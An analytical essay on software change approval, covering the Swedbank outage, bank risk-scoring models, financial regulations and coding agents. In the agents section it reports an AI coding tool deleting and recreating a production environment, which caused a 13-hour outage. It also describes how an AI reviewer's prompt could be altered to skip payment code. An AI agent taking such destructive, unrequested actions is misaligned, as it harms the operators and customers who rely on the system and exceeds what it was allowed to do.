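On 28 April 2022 Swedbank changed a central system so that it could report information required under new EU sanctions. An outside supplier had developed the system, which affected 49 important services, including online and mobile banking. During the change, somebody set the system's parameters incorrectly by hand. About 1.7 million deposits stopped, and almost 960,000 customers saw balances that wrongly showed money missing. About 160,000 of them could not make payments.

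By early on 30 April the bank had confirmed that transactions and balances were correct, but the repair delayed 2.1 million payments through Bankgiro, a Swedish payment system, and made some customers' cash deposits appear twice. Those customers could spend money they didn't have, and some had negative balances after the bank corrected the error. Swedbank considered the technical errors resolved on 4 May and, a week later, considered the crisis over.

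Swedbank employees did not follow the bank's change process. The rules required CAB approval because the change took place outside the bank's normal service window, but nobody asked the board. The employees also made the change without a formal request, a specification, a risk assessment or a recovery plan. They did not tell the supplier they were going ahead, although it had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the idea. Urgency is a poor excuse, since the sanctions report was not due until 27 May.

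The board therefore never had a chance to catch the mistake, and it is unclear whether it would have. An expert might have noticed the wrong setting if it was in the written request, but no earlier meeting could have caught a typing error made during the work. Swedbank's rules also required the CAB to consider when customers receive their salaries, and this change went in when most people were being paid and had bills to pay. A board that followed those rules would have had good reason to postpone it.

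The missing recovery plan probably mattered as well. Swedbank told Finansinspektionen that ignoring the process had most likely slowed its analysis of the incident and increased the damage. This is plausible, but the bank had an interest in saying it, because it was also arguing that its process was sound and that employees had merely failed to follow it.

Finansinspektionen rejected the bank's defence. The law required not only good written procedures but also controls to make people follow them, and none of the bank's controls had detected the deviation. The regulator fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, out of a maximum of 7.1 billion. It treated the violation as a single event because it had investigated only this incident and had no basis for concluding that such lapses were regular. In its response, Swedbank accepted that it had made the change without following its own procedures.

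Long (2023), in *This $80m Banking Incident shows that Change Controls don't work*, argues from this case that a fully documented change can still carry unnoticed risks, and that companies should make changes smaller and automate their controls. He writes for Kosli, which sells software for that purpose. His general argument may be right, but the change in this case had no documents and no approval, so it isn't evidence that documented, approved changes are unsafe. A peer-review rule would also have failed if an employee could alter the live system without a colleague's consent.

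Long is more persuasive when he points out that an approval process covers only the changes people submit to it. He asks how many similar changes had gone unnoticed because they caused no outage, and recommends monitoring live systems to find them. Visible Ops, one of the best-known defences of the change controls he criticises, gave much the same advice when it told managers to match every detected change to an approved request.

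The Swedbank case is evidence against unenforced approval, whoever gives it. It doesn't explain why the employees skipped the process, so it can't show whether they would have been less likely to skip a quicker one. After the outage, Swedbank introduced more extensive compulsory annual training and began building a system control to ensure that changes follow the process. The control is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on employees remembering their training when a change seems too simple to need a meeting.

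## Can risky changes be identified before release?

Any policy that treats changes differently by risk has to sort them before release. Under ITIL, significant changes go to a higher authority, and routine ones are approved in advance on the assumption that they stay harmless. DORA recommends that teams detect high-risk changes early. If the sorting is little better than chance, reviewers spend their time on harmless changes while dangerous ones go through the faster process.

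Changes that UK financial firms classed as major failed more than twice as often as the average, so the firms had some success in identifying riskier changes as a group. It is harder to say whether anyone can identify the individual changes that will fail, and two banks have recently published data on this question.

### Measuring a risk score

Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 changes in a year and 20 of them cause incidents. The base rate, the share of all changes that cause harm, is 2 per cent. A scoring system flags 100 changes as high-risk, and 12 of these are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that are harmful, is 12 per cent. Its recall, the share of harmful changes that it flags, is 60 per cent (12 of 20). The other eight harmful changes are among the 900 it rated low-risk.

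Precision and recall depend on the score at which the company starts flagging changes. A lower threshold catches more harmful changes but usually adds false alarms. A third measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), evaluates the whole ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful changes score 80 and 40, and three harmless ones score 60, 30 and 10, there are six possible pairs. The harmful change scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

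Accuracy, the share of all changes that the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when harm is rare. A system that flagged nothing would classify 980 of the retailer's 1,000 changes correctly, an accuracy of 98 per cent.

### ING's rules and its models

*Learning from Change*, a study by the Dutch bank ING and Delft University of Technology, covers 175,000 changes that ING made between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4 per cent of them caused an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels.

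ING already had a rule-based risk score from 0 to 100. It is based on how likely a change is to fail (using its complexity and the history of incidents, for example) and how much damage a failure would do. Changes that score 60 or more count as high-risk, and approvers see the score when they decide. In a two-month test on 30,000 changes, the score had an AUC of 0.55, which is close to chance. Its precision was 0.04, meaning that one flagged change in 25 caused a high-priority incident, compared with about one in 42 of all changes.

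These figures may somewhat understate the accuracy of the rules, because people acted on the scores. If a high score leads an engineer to fix her rollback plan and the change then succeeds, the score counts as a false alarm.

The researchers compared the rules with three machine-learning models: HGBC, LightGBM and XGBoost. All three build many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the models on the first eight months of data, set thresholds on the next two months and tested on the last two. This order matters because a model in use has to predict future changes from past ones.

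| Method | Precision | "Weighted recall" | AUC | Harmful changes caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 75% |
| HGBC | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 10% |
| LightGBM | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 6% |
| XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 20% |

The researchers judged LightGBM the best, largely because of its weighted recall, and took the rules' 0.56 to mean that the rules had identified 56 per cent of the harmful changes. Their formula measures something else. It calculates recall separately for harmful and harmless changes, then averages the two according to the size of each class:

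weighted recall = Σ (n_c ÷ N) × (TP_c ÷ n_c) = Σ TP_c ÷ N

Here n_c is the number of changes in a class, TP_c is the number of those classified correctly, and N is the total number of changes. The n_c cancels, which leaves accuracy, the share of all changes classified correctly. At a base rate of 2.4 per cent, a system that flagged nothing would score 0.976, higher than every method in the table.

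The last column of the table is an estimate of the true recall, which the researchers don't report. If the test months had the same base rate as the whole year, 720 of the 30,000 changes were harmful. An accuracy of 0.91 means that LightGBM made 2,700 mistakes, each of them either a missed harmful change or a false alarm. If it flagged F changes, a precision of 0.02 means that 0.02F were harmful and 0.98F were not:

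(720 − 0.02F) + 0.98F = 2,700, so F ≈ 2,060

LightGBM therefore caught about 41 of the 720 harmful changes, or 6 per cent. These estimates are rough because the published figures have only two decimal places. For example, the rules' precision could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.045, which puts their recall between about 65 and 86 per cent. The researchers also gave severe incidents extra weight in their evaluation. If the formula includes those weights, a system that flagged nothing would score between 0.89 and 0.93, and LightGBM's estimated recall would be lower.

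On these estimates, the model with the highest "weighted recall" caught the fewest harmful changes. The rules caught the most, but only by flagging about 45 per cent of all changes. XGBoost had the best AUC, so machine learning ranked ING's changes better than the rules did. But none of the four methods came close to separating harmful changes from harmless ones at its chosen threshold.

### The questionnaire at the Royal Bank of Canada

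Many organisations have the person who wants the change assess its risk through a questionnaire, as VCU does. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at the Royal Bank of Canada. These questionnaires typically cover how much the change will affect, how thoroughly the team has tested it, whether the team can reverse it and whether regulators would care. The answers earn points, and the total determines the risk level.

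Requesters who understand the scoring can lower the total without lying outright. An engineer who knows that answering "partly tested" leads to an extra meeting may decide that her tests were complete enough. Honest answers can also be wrong, because the requester may not know which other systems depend on hers. At the bank, most requests were rated low-risk, including some that later caused incidents. The questionnaire identified only about 20 per cent of the changes that caused major incidents.

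Approvers tried to find the missing information themselves. About four people reviewed each request, for ten minutes on average, and they sometimes had to look up dependencies and past incidents in several tools. Their findings rarely changed the official score.

The bank's staff built SENTRY to score changes without the requester's own assessment. It gives an XGBoost model 28 facts about each change, such as how critical the application is, how many systems depend on it and how many incidents it has had recently. One fact comes from a search for the 100 past changes with the most similar descriptions and plans. Each one that caused an incident raises the new change's score, and raises it more if the incident was severe or the match was close. The requester still writes the text that the search uses, so a bland description might lower the score, but this is harder to exploit than a known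 points table.

The team considered having a large language model score each request, but rejected the idea because the same request could get different scores on different runs, and an auditor needs to be able to reproduce a score.

SENTRY's test set had 203 changes, of which 35 had caused major incidents. The model flagged 22 of the 35, a recall of 63 per cent. It also flagged 18 of the 168 others, so its precision was 55 per cent. Its AUC was 0.87. With only 35 harmful changes in the test, the true recall could plausibly be between 46 and 77 per cent.

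The model clearly did better than chance, but the gap between 63 and 20 per cent may overstate its advantage over the questionnaire. Any system can catch more harmful changes by flagging more changes, and Arulpragasam and colleagues don't report how many harmless ones the questionnaire flagged. If extra scrutiny prevented some of the failures the questionnaire predicted, its score also has the same bias as that of ING's rules.

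The most informative of the 28 facts was whether the change was a standard change. It accounted for 15.3 per cent of the model's total gain, a measure of how much each fact improves the sorting, while the next fact accounted for 5.4 per cent. Gain doesn't show whether a fact raises or lowers the predicted risk, and the paper doesn't give the direction. Standard changes were probably safer, which would support ITIL's classes, but they could have been riskier if engineers at the bank often mislabelled risky work as standard.

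### The same model at a realistic base rate

About 17 per cent of the changes in SENTRY's test set were harmful, because the bank included every change that had caused a major incident but only a sample of the rest. This is a sensible way to train a model when harm is rare, but it makes the precision look much better than it would be in daily use, where harmless changes, and therefore false alarms, are far more common.

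The correction requires the recall r, the false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless changes that the model flags) and the base rate b.

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

SENTRY's recall was 62.9 per cent (22/35) and its false-alarm rate was 10.7 per cent (18/168). The right-hand column below applies both rates to 100,000 changes at ING's base rate of 2.4 per cent.

| | SENTRY's test set | 100,000 changes at ING's base rate |
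|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 35 | 2,400 |
| Harmful changes flagged | 22 | about 1,510 |
| Harmless changes flagged | 18 | about 10,460 |
| Precision | 55% | about 13% |
| Harmful changes rated low-risk | 13 | about 890 |

Seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the model's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.7 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

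The calculation applies one bank's base rate to another bank's model, so it is only an illustration. Some of the changes counted as harmless in SENTRY's sample had caused minor incidents, and these may look more dangerous than ordinary changes. If so, the real false-alarm rate would be lower. However, the Royal Bank of Canada's own base rate is probably far below 2.4 per cent, because it counts only major incidents and, over five and a half years, found about 183 changes that had caused one. If the bank makes 100,000 changes a year, about 33 cause major incidents. At the test set's error rates, SENTRY would catch 21 of those and raise more than 10,000 false alarms.

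A score like this is still useful for deciding which changes to review first. In the right-hand column, the model flags 12 per cent of all changes, and these include 63 per cent of the harmful ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes would see about five times as many harmful changes as if they read the same number at random.

But changes in the low tier can still cause harm. The tier's 88,000 changes include 890 harmful ones, a rate of 1 per cent compared with 2.4 per cent for all changes. An organisation that releases low-tier changes without individual approval still needs other protection, such as automated tests, gradual release and a quick rollback.

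ING's researchers also recommend using their predictions to rank changes, because engineers start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. They suggest that low-risk changes could then go through automatically, but their results give little support for this. On the estimates above, about 680 of the 27,900 changes that LightGBM left unflagged were harmful. That is 2.4 per cent, the same rate as for all changes, so the unflagged changes were no safer than a random selection.

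### Scoring the code

The banks' models rely mostly on the change record. Software companies can also score the code in each change. Research on this approach, usually called just-in-time defect prediction, is older and more extensive. The base rate causes the same problem here.

In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found that models for predicting which commits introduce security flaws performed far worse on realistic data. They used over a million commits from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. Earlier studies had tested models only on commits that introduced a flaw or fixed one, in roughly equal numbers. On that kind of data from Linux, eight techniques had an average PR-AUC of 0.805. (PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing scores about the proportion of flawed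 commits in the data.) When the researchers added all the ordinary commits, there were 217 safe commits for every flawed one, and the average fell to 0.016, still three or four times better than random. But JIT-Fine, the best existing technique on FFmpeg's balanced data, scored 0.005 on the full Linux data, no better than chance. Standard remedies for rare cases, such as duplicating them in the training data, did not help.

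Published precision figures therefore mean little without the base rate. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) presents a free tool that scores pull requests with a fine-tuned language model. The tool reached an AUC of 0.895 and a precision of 0.49 on commits from 14 open-source projects, but 26 per cent of the commits in that collection had introduced bugs, which is far higher than the production failure rate at all but a few companies.

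The most impressive recent figures come from Amazon's Prime Video, which blocks all releases during big live events and would like to let the safe ones through. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used data that kept the natural base rate of harmful commits, about 5 per cent (149 of 2,980). Its XGBoost model had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.79, so it caught about 117 of the 149 harmful commits, with about nine false alarms.

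There are two reasons to expect worse results in use. The team divided the commits into training and test groups at random, so the model could be trained on commits made after those it was tested on. The 149 commits also came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related commits may have been split between the two groups. The team plans to run the model silently alongside real releases, which will be a much better test.

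The same study compared XGBoost with asking a general-purpose language model whether a commit was risky. Two Claude models from 2025 had a precision between 0.09 and 0.16. The newer one did better, so current models may have improved further. The study also found that the structure and complexity of the code predicted harm much better than the number of lines changed, so organisations that treat every small change as low-risk may miss harmful ones.

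### Meta's ranking

Meta has the longest published record of using such scores in production. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on past changes and tested them on 181,052 later ones from the summer and early autumn of 2023. Of these later changes, 305 (0.17 per cent) caused a severe incident.

| Changes held back | Severe incidents caught by the older statistical model | Severe incidents caught by the best language model |
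|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta varies the share of changes it holds back. It holds back the riskiest 5 per cent at weekends, when few engineers are around to fix problems, and the riskiest half at the busiest times, such as around Black Friday. Engineers can wait until the restriction ends, reduce the risk of the change or ask a manager for an exception. "Caught" means only that the model would have held the change back; somebody still has to find the fault.

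The ranking is good, but severe incidents are so rare that even in the riskiest tenth, nearly all changes are harmless. That tenth contains about 18,100 changes and 129 of the severe incidents, so reviewers would have to examine about 140 changes for each harmful one. The safer half contains 11.5 per cent of the severe incidents, or about 35. A change in that half has roughly a one in 2,600 chance of causing a severe incident, compared with one in 590 for the average change. Many companies would accept that risk for an ordinary change, but perhaps not for one that could stop all payments. The scores estimate only how likely an incident is, so a company also needs to consider how much a failure would affect.

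Engineers have little reason to trust a warning that is wrong 139 times out of 140. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models for such rare events "tend to perform poorly", and report that Meta's engineers want to know why a change looks risky. They propose highlighting the two blocks of code that most influenced the model's score. In changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered the faulty lines 54 per cent of the time, and engineers had to read only 26 per cent of the changed lines. That is about twice as good as highlighting the same amount of code at random, but an engineer who reads only the highlighted code could be misled.

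Meta now also uses the score to let some low-risk changes through without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which had released more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. In the 2024 test, the half of changes that the score ranked safer caused severe incidents at about one eighth the rate of the riskier half. The measures aren't identical, and Meta has since improved the score, but the larger gap with RADAR suggests that much of its safety record comes from its other checks. For example, it excludes sensitive code, and a second AI system must read most changes and find no sign of risk.

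RADAR is the best evidence so far that a company can identify a very safe group of changes in advance, if it combines a score with other filters. It doesn't show that skipping human review made no difference, because Meta selected low-risk changes rather than assigning changes at random. A random trial, like the one a bank could use to test its board, would settle this. The sample would have to be very large because incidents in this group are so rare, but Meta's system reviews up to 25,000 changes a day.

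## Do regulations require a separate approving body?

The main rules on software changes in finance and government don't require a change advisory board, though a company that wants to release low-risk changes without one, as Meta does, may be told that its auditors do. The rules require somebody to approve changes and leave a record. Most also call for segregation of duties, which means that nobody may both make a change and approve it. They differ on how independent the approver must be from the author of the change. The strictest, an EU rule for financial firms, may rule out approval by a close colleague.

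### What the rules require

Neither section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 nor the standard for the audit it requires mentions a CAB. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on that assessment, according to the PCAOB, the board that oversees those auditors. The PCAOB's standard for the audit, *AS 2201*, concerns "the effectiveness of internal control over financial reporting".

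A faulty or dishonest change to an accounting program could make the accounts wrong, so auditors test IT general controls, the controls over the systems that produce the figures. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from an audit firm, lists program change as one of four kinds of these controls, along with user access, computer operations and program development.

A recorded review by a teammate can pass such an audit if the auditor is satisfied that the review works and can't be bypassed. Some auditors may accept the approval shown on the pull request, while others may also ask who can switch off the setting that blocks unapproved merges, because anyone who can do that can release their own work without review.

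Auditors also test the controls that a company claims to have. If its policy requires every significant change to go to a CAB, one that skips the board is a control failure, even if two engineers reviewed every line. Much of the belief that auditors require a board probably comes from this. But a company can revise such a policy, as Wendy's did with the process its auditor had certified.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets more specific rules for companies that handle payment cards. They must review their own software for security flaws before release, manually, automatically or both. If people do the review, they must be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management must also approve the code. "Management" includes anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed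 the code.

Under PCI DSS, a teammate can review the code manually, but management must also approve the release. The reviewer and the manager can both belong to the author's team. *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice's explanation of an earlier version of the standard, says that management doesn't have to review the code, only to sign off that the team has made the necessary corrections.

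A separate PCI DSS rule requires "Documented change approval by authorized parties" for every change to a production system, including changes to hardware and settings. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, approvers should have the authority to approve the change and know enough to understand what it will affect. A board of managers removed from the work could find that harder to satisfy than a colleague of the person making the change would.

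Auditors' advice doesn't always match the current text of PCI DSS. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews* says that someone other than the author must review the code, manually or automatically, and cites requirement 6.3.2. In version 4.0.1, requirement 6.3.2 covers keeping an inventory of software, and the explicit ban on authors reviewing their own code applies only to manual reviews.

Control CM-3 in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use, comes closest to requiring a board. Under CM-3, an organisation reviews proposed changes, approves or rejects them with their security effects in mind, and names a body to coordinate and oversee the process. The body may be a committee, but the organisation chooses it and decides when it meets. Overseeing the process doesn't mean voting on each change, so teammates could approve routine changes while a monthly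 group checks that the process is working. A cautious assessor might still expect the group to see the riskier changes.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (unrelated to the DORA research programme) governs IT risk in financial firms. Article 9 requires documented procedures for managing changes, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out what those procedures must contain. They must include "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The rule covers all changes, though a firm may approve an emergency change after making it.

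Whether a teammate is independent enough to approve a change depends on what "function" means. If it means a department, the payments team cannot approve its own changes. If it means a person's role in a particular change, engineers on that team could approve each other's work. The regulation's preamble supports the stricter reading, because it gives conflicts of interest as a reason for the separation, and a teammate working to the same deadline has a conflict of interest. But the preamble also says that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's size and risks, which may help a firm with only one team.

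A bank that wants to rely on review within the team should therefore ask its supervisor first. Even on the strict reading, the bank wouldn't need a committee, since a qualified engineer from another department could approve the change.

### Collusion and deference within a team

DORA argues that peer review satisfies segregation of duties if the team's development platform records the reviews, comments and approvals. It interprets segregation of duties as requiring someone other than the author to approve each change, so that nobody controls the process from end to end. This approach fits Sarbanes-Oxley audits well. It doesn't meet the PCI rule on manual reviews, which also requires management approval, and it doesn't address the EU rule that the approver be separate from the requester.

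The most serious objection is that teammates aren't independent of each other. The PCI Security Standards Council says that separating roles reduces the chance of fraud because "two people would need to collude in order to hide an activity". Two people who share an office and a manager can collude more easily than strangers. Deference is probably more common than collusion. A new engineer may approve the lead developer's change in a minute because she assumes he is right, and the record will look the same as if she had spent an hour reviewing it.

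A board doesn't solve either problem, because its members rarely read the code. An engineer who wanted to hide a malicious line would describe the change as harmless on the request form, and the board would approve it based on that description.

Choosing the reviewer at random would help more. Suppose a dishonest engineer has five teammates, one of whom will approve anything. He succeeds every time if he picks his own reviewer, but if the platform picks, one bad change has a one in five chance of reaching his accomplice, and a fraud that needs three changes has a one in 125 chance of succeeding. This works only if he can't withdraw and resubmit the request until the platform assigns his accomplice. For the riskiest code, the company could require a reviewer from another team, who would know the code less well but have less reason to defer to its author.

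Very small teams can't separate every role. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts additional procedural controls where staff are few. In its example, a developer who is also an administrator uses a powerful account in the development environment and a separate, limited account in production.

### FedRAMP's change from permission to notice

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, no longer approves most changes in advance. It used to require providers to request permission for significant changes, meaning changes likely to affect a system's security or privacy. Routine ones were already exempt under the process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*.

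In *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), FedRAMP ranked changes by impact and expected agencies to allow for the risk of later changes when they authorised a service. In February 2026, it announced support for wide adoption of notification, which was still optional (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), came out in June. From 1 January 2027, they bind providers that already hold a certification, with grace periods after that date.

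| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and code fixes | Give no formal notice |
| Adaptive | A feature that took several weeks to build | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving from virtual machines to containers | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after verifying the change |
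| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Undergo a new assessment |

An agency that objects to a planned change can reconsider whether to use the service, but the provider doesn't need its consent. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and send the notices afterwards. FedRAMP can reinstate the prior approval requirement for a provider under a corrective action plan.

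This process still requires approval. Each notice must give the name and title of the person who approved the change, and FedRAMP still expects strict change management. Under the rules, the provider makes the decision instead of the government, but the rules don't specify whether a board or a colleague should make it.

The provider also chooses each change's category, which creates the same temptation to mislabel that exists with ITIL's standard class. It must keep records of how it classified each change, and FedRAMP can ask to see them. The rules are not yet compulsory for existing providers, so it is too early to know whether requiring notification leads to more failed changes than requiring permission did.

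### Who is the author when an agent writes the code?

PCI DSS and the EU standards both date from 2024 and don't address coding agents. Suppose an engineer at the retailer asks an agent to record the currency of every payment. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request from its own account. The engineer then reads, approves and merges it.

If the agent counts as the author, the person using it is a different individual, so her review appears to meet the PCI rule. A platform that blocks people from approving their own pull requests might also accept her approval, because she and the agent have separate accounts. Yet one person has put a change into production without anyone else seeing it, which segregation of duties should prevent.

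Recent guidance supports treating her as the author. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, an AI system cannot take responsibility, so one person must answer for what it does. In July 2026 the security company atsec described its own policy in the Council's *The AI Exchange*. The policy forbids using AI tools "for authorship" and requires the responsible employee to review the tools' output manually. If that employee is the author, she is reviewing her own work, and a second person still has to review it.

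In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO says that ordinary controls such as segregation of duties remain necessary. COSO is a committee of accounting and auditing bodies whose framework many companies use for their section 404 assessments. Although one of the paper's examples is a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it, the example illustrates a way of working with AI, not a way of approving changes.

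The EU standards require the function that approves a change to be independent of the function that requested it. The engineer requested the change, so it hardly matters under these standards whether the engineer or the agent counts as its author. Under the other rules, it is sensible to treat whoever prompted the agent as the author, but this is an inference from the purpose of segregation of duties. The PCI principles are also guidance that assessors don't have to enforce.

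It is harder to separate author from approver when an agent picks up a request from a queue without anyone prompting it directly. The company could then bar both the person who wrote the request and the person responsible for the agent from approving the result. It is also harder when a reviewer tells the agent to fix a fault and the agent rewrites half the change, because the reviewer is then partly the author. The simplest remedy is for the engineer who started the work to review the new edits, so that each of them has checked what the other asked for.

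### Can an AI reviewer be the second party?

PCI DSS permits automated code review, so an AI system can probably review code changes, but it shouldn't approve them. The PCI Security Standards Council lists "providing management-level authorization or approvals" among the tasks unsuitable for AI, and says companies should not fully automate the route from writing code to deploying it. The Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) similarly allows AI to help review documents in an audit but not to be the assessor.

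However, an AI system may advise the human approver and carry out the decision. For patches, the PCI Security Standards Council allows anything from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. A blanket approval is much like an ITIL standard change.

The table applies the rules to the retailer's currency change, counting the engineer who prompted the agent as its author.

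| Who checks and approves the change | Enough for PCI DSS? | Enough for the EU standards? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer does both | No | No, because she requested it |
| A teammate does both | Only with management approval as well | Depends on the meaning of "function" |
| An AI reviewer checks and the engineer approves | Unclear | No, because she requested it |
| An AI reviewer checks and an authorised teammate approves | Probably | Depends on the meaning of "function" |

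It is unclear whether PCI DSS allows the third arrangement. The rule on automated review doesn't exclude it, but the purpose of separating roles does. The fourth arrangement could reduce the number of people involved from three to two, because the requirement for separate management approval of the code is part of the rule on manual reviews. An assessor might not accept this reduction, because the 2024 text was probably written with conventional scanning tools in mind.

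Financial auditors would also ask how much the company relies on the AI reviewer. According to BDO, COSO uses "reliance" to describe managers using an AI system's output in a control without adequately checking it themselves. A teammate who approves a change only because the AI reviewer found nothing wrong is relying on it in this sense. Controls over the reviewer itself, such as limits on who can change its model or instructions, then become much more important.

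Doeren Mayhew's *COSO releases generative AI roadmap* recommends separating the configuration of AI from the authority to approve. Otherwise, an engineer who can edit the AI reviewer's prompt could tell it to ignore the payments code. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* warns that companies may check segregation of duties for each account but not across a whole chain of agents. One agent could write a change, another review it and a third deploy it, each with its own account, while all three follow the same engineer's instructions.

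Advisers disagree on how much separation low-risk work needs. Deloitte's *COSO releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends adjusting human review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. The PCI rule on manual reviews has no exception for harmless changes.

Separate accounts and instructions still don't make an AI reviewer independent if it runs on the same model as the author. A model that writes faulty code because of a misunderstanding may miss the fault when it reviews the code. For example, the retailer's agent might mark every old payment as pounds when some were in euros. A second copy of the model, with the same training and the same written request, may accept that choice.

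Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the AI reviewer misses one fault in five when the company tests it on code written by people. At that rate, it would miss 10 of the agent's faults. But if 30 of the 50 come from misunderstandings that the agent and reviewer share as copies of the same model, the reviewer may miss all 30, plus four of the other 20. That would make 34 missed faults, more than three times the number expected from the test.

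KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* warns that an agent may also explain away another agent's mistake, or rely on it because checking isn't part of its task. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. A model from another company should share fewer errors, but it may have been trained on much of the same public code. If the written request is wrong, both models will start from the same mistake. Human teammates also share blind spots, especially if they learned the system from the same person.

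A company can measure the overlap before it relies on an AI reviewer. It would collect the agent's past changes in which people or live incidents had revealed faults, mix them with sound changes, and count how many of the faults the reviewer finds. The sample should exclude faults that the same reviewer caught first, because they would exaggerate its ability to find faults.

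## Do changes written by AI agents need heavier approval?

Since neither PCI DSS nor the EU standards address coding agents, each company decides whether an agent's change needs more approval than an engineer's. Some people want stricter approval for everything an agent writes, while others would base approval only on what a change could break, regardless of who wrote it. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether agents' changes fail more often than people's, but they suggest that people read code less closely once agents produce a lot of it.

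### The case for a stricter route

Supporters of stricter approval argue first that an agent can write a change in minutes that takes a person half an hour to read, so reviewers either fall behind or start to skim.

They also expect agents to make unfamiliar mistakes. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes to a cost calculator for customers. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An engineer repairing a fault would probably not start by deleting the system around it. Amazon called the incident "extremely limited" and denied that the AI had caused it. AWS still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", The Stack reported. Engineers had let the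 tool act on its own, so the case better supports restricting what an agent can do alone than adding a second approver to every pull request.

An agent's mistakes may also be more widespread. An engineer who misunderstands how refunds work will get them wrong in her own changes, but a model that makes the same mistake may repeat it for every team that uses it.

Finally, nobody may fully understand an agent's code. When checkout fails at night, the engineer on duty phones whoever submitted the latest change, and that person may only have skimmed what the agent produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI tools weakened developers' understanding of their code, but also an experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to work on later.

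### The case for ignoring authorship

Opponents reply that an agent's spelling correction is harmless, while a senior engineer's one-line edit to the payments code can halt sales. Suppose the retailer makes 4,000 changes a year, 400 of them to payments, and agents write half the payments changes and half the rest. Suppose also that engineers' changes cause incidents 6 per cent of the time in payments and 1 per cent elsewhere, and that agents' changes do so one and a half times as often (9 and 1.5 per cent).

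| Changes that get extra review | Number | Harmful changes among them | Harmful per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 4,000 | 75 | 1.9 |
| Everything agents wrote | 2,000 | 45 | 2.3 |
| Everything that touches payments | 400 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Agents' changes to payments | 200 | 18 | 9.0 |

Reviewers who read every change the agents wrote would find harmful ones only slightly more often than if they chose changes at random. If they read the payments changes instead, they would find harmful ones about four times as often. Within payments, agents' changes fail 9 per cent of the time and engineers' changes 6 per cent, so authorship could still be a useful second factor if agents really do fail more often.

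Authorship is also hard to record. The company that He and colleagues studied labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and it logs who uses its two main AI coding tools. Of 113 developers with no logged use, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. The two records did not match even though nobody had an obvious reason to hide anything. If the label meant a longer wait, an engineer could paste in an agent's code and submit it as her own.

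The label also becomes less useful as agents write more of the changes. By April 2026 it covered about 90 per cent of that company's pull requests, so a stricter approval route for AI-written changes would have applied to nearly every change.

### DORA's surveys of AI use

The best-known evidence that AI makes delivery less stable comes from DORA. In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability, according to TechTarget. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on about 5,000 respondents, found that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

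The two surveys don't show whether the instability problem is growing or shrinking. In 2025 DORA switched to measuring effects in standard deviations, so the new figures aren't comparable with the 7.2 per cent.

DORA writes that AI "increases" instability, but a survey of this kind can't show that AI is the cause. Teams under pressure to deliver may adopt AI faster and also release more faults. Respondents can also use AI heavily without letting an agent write whole changes, so the survey doesn't compare agents' changes with people's.

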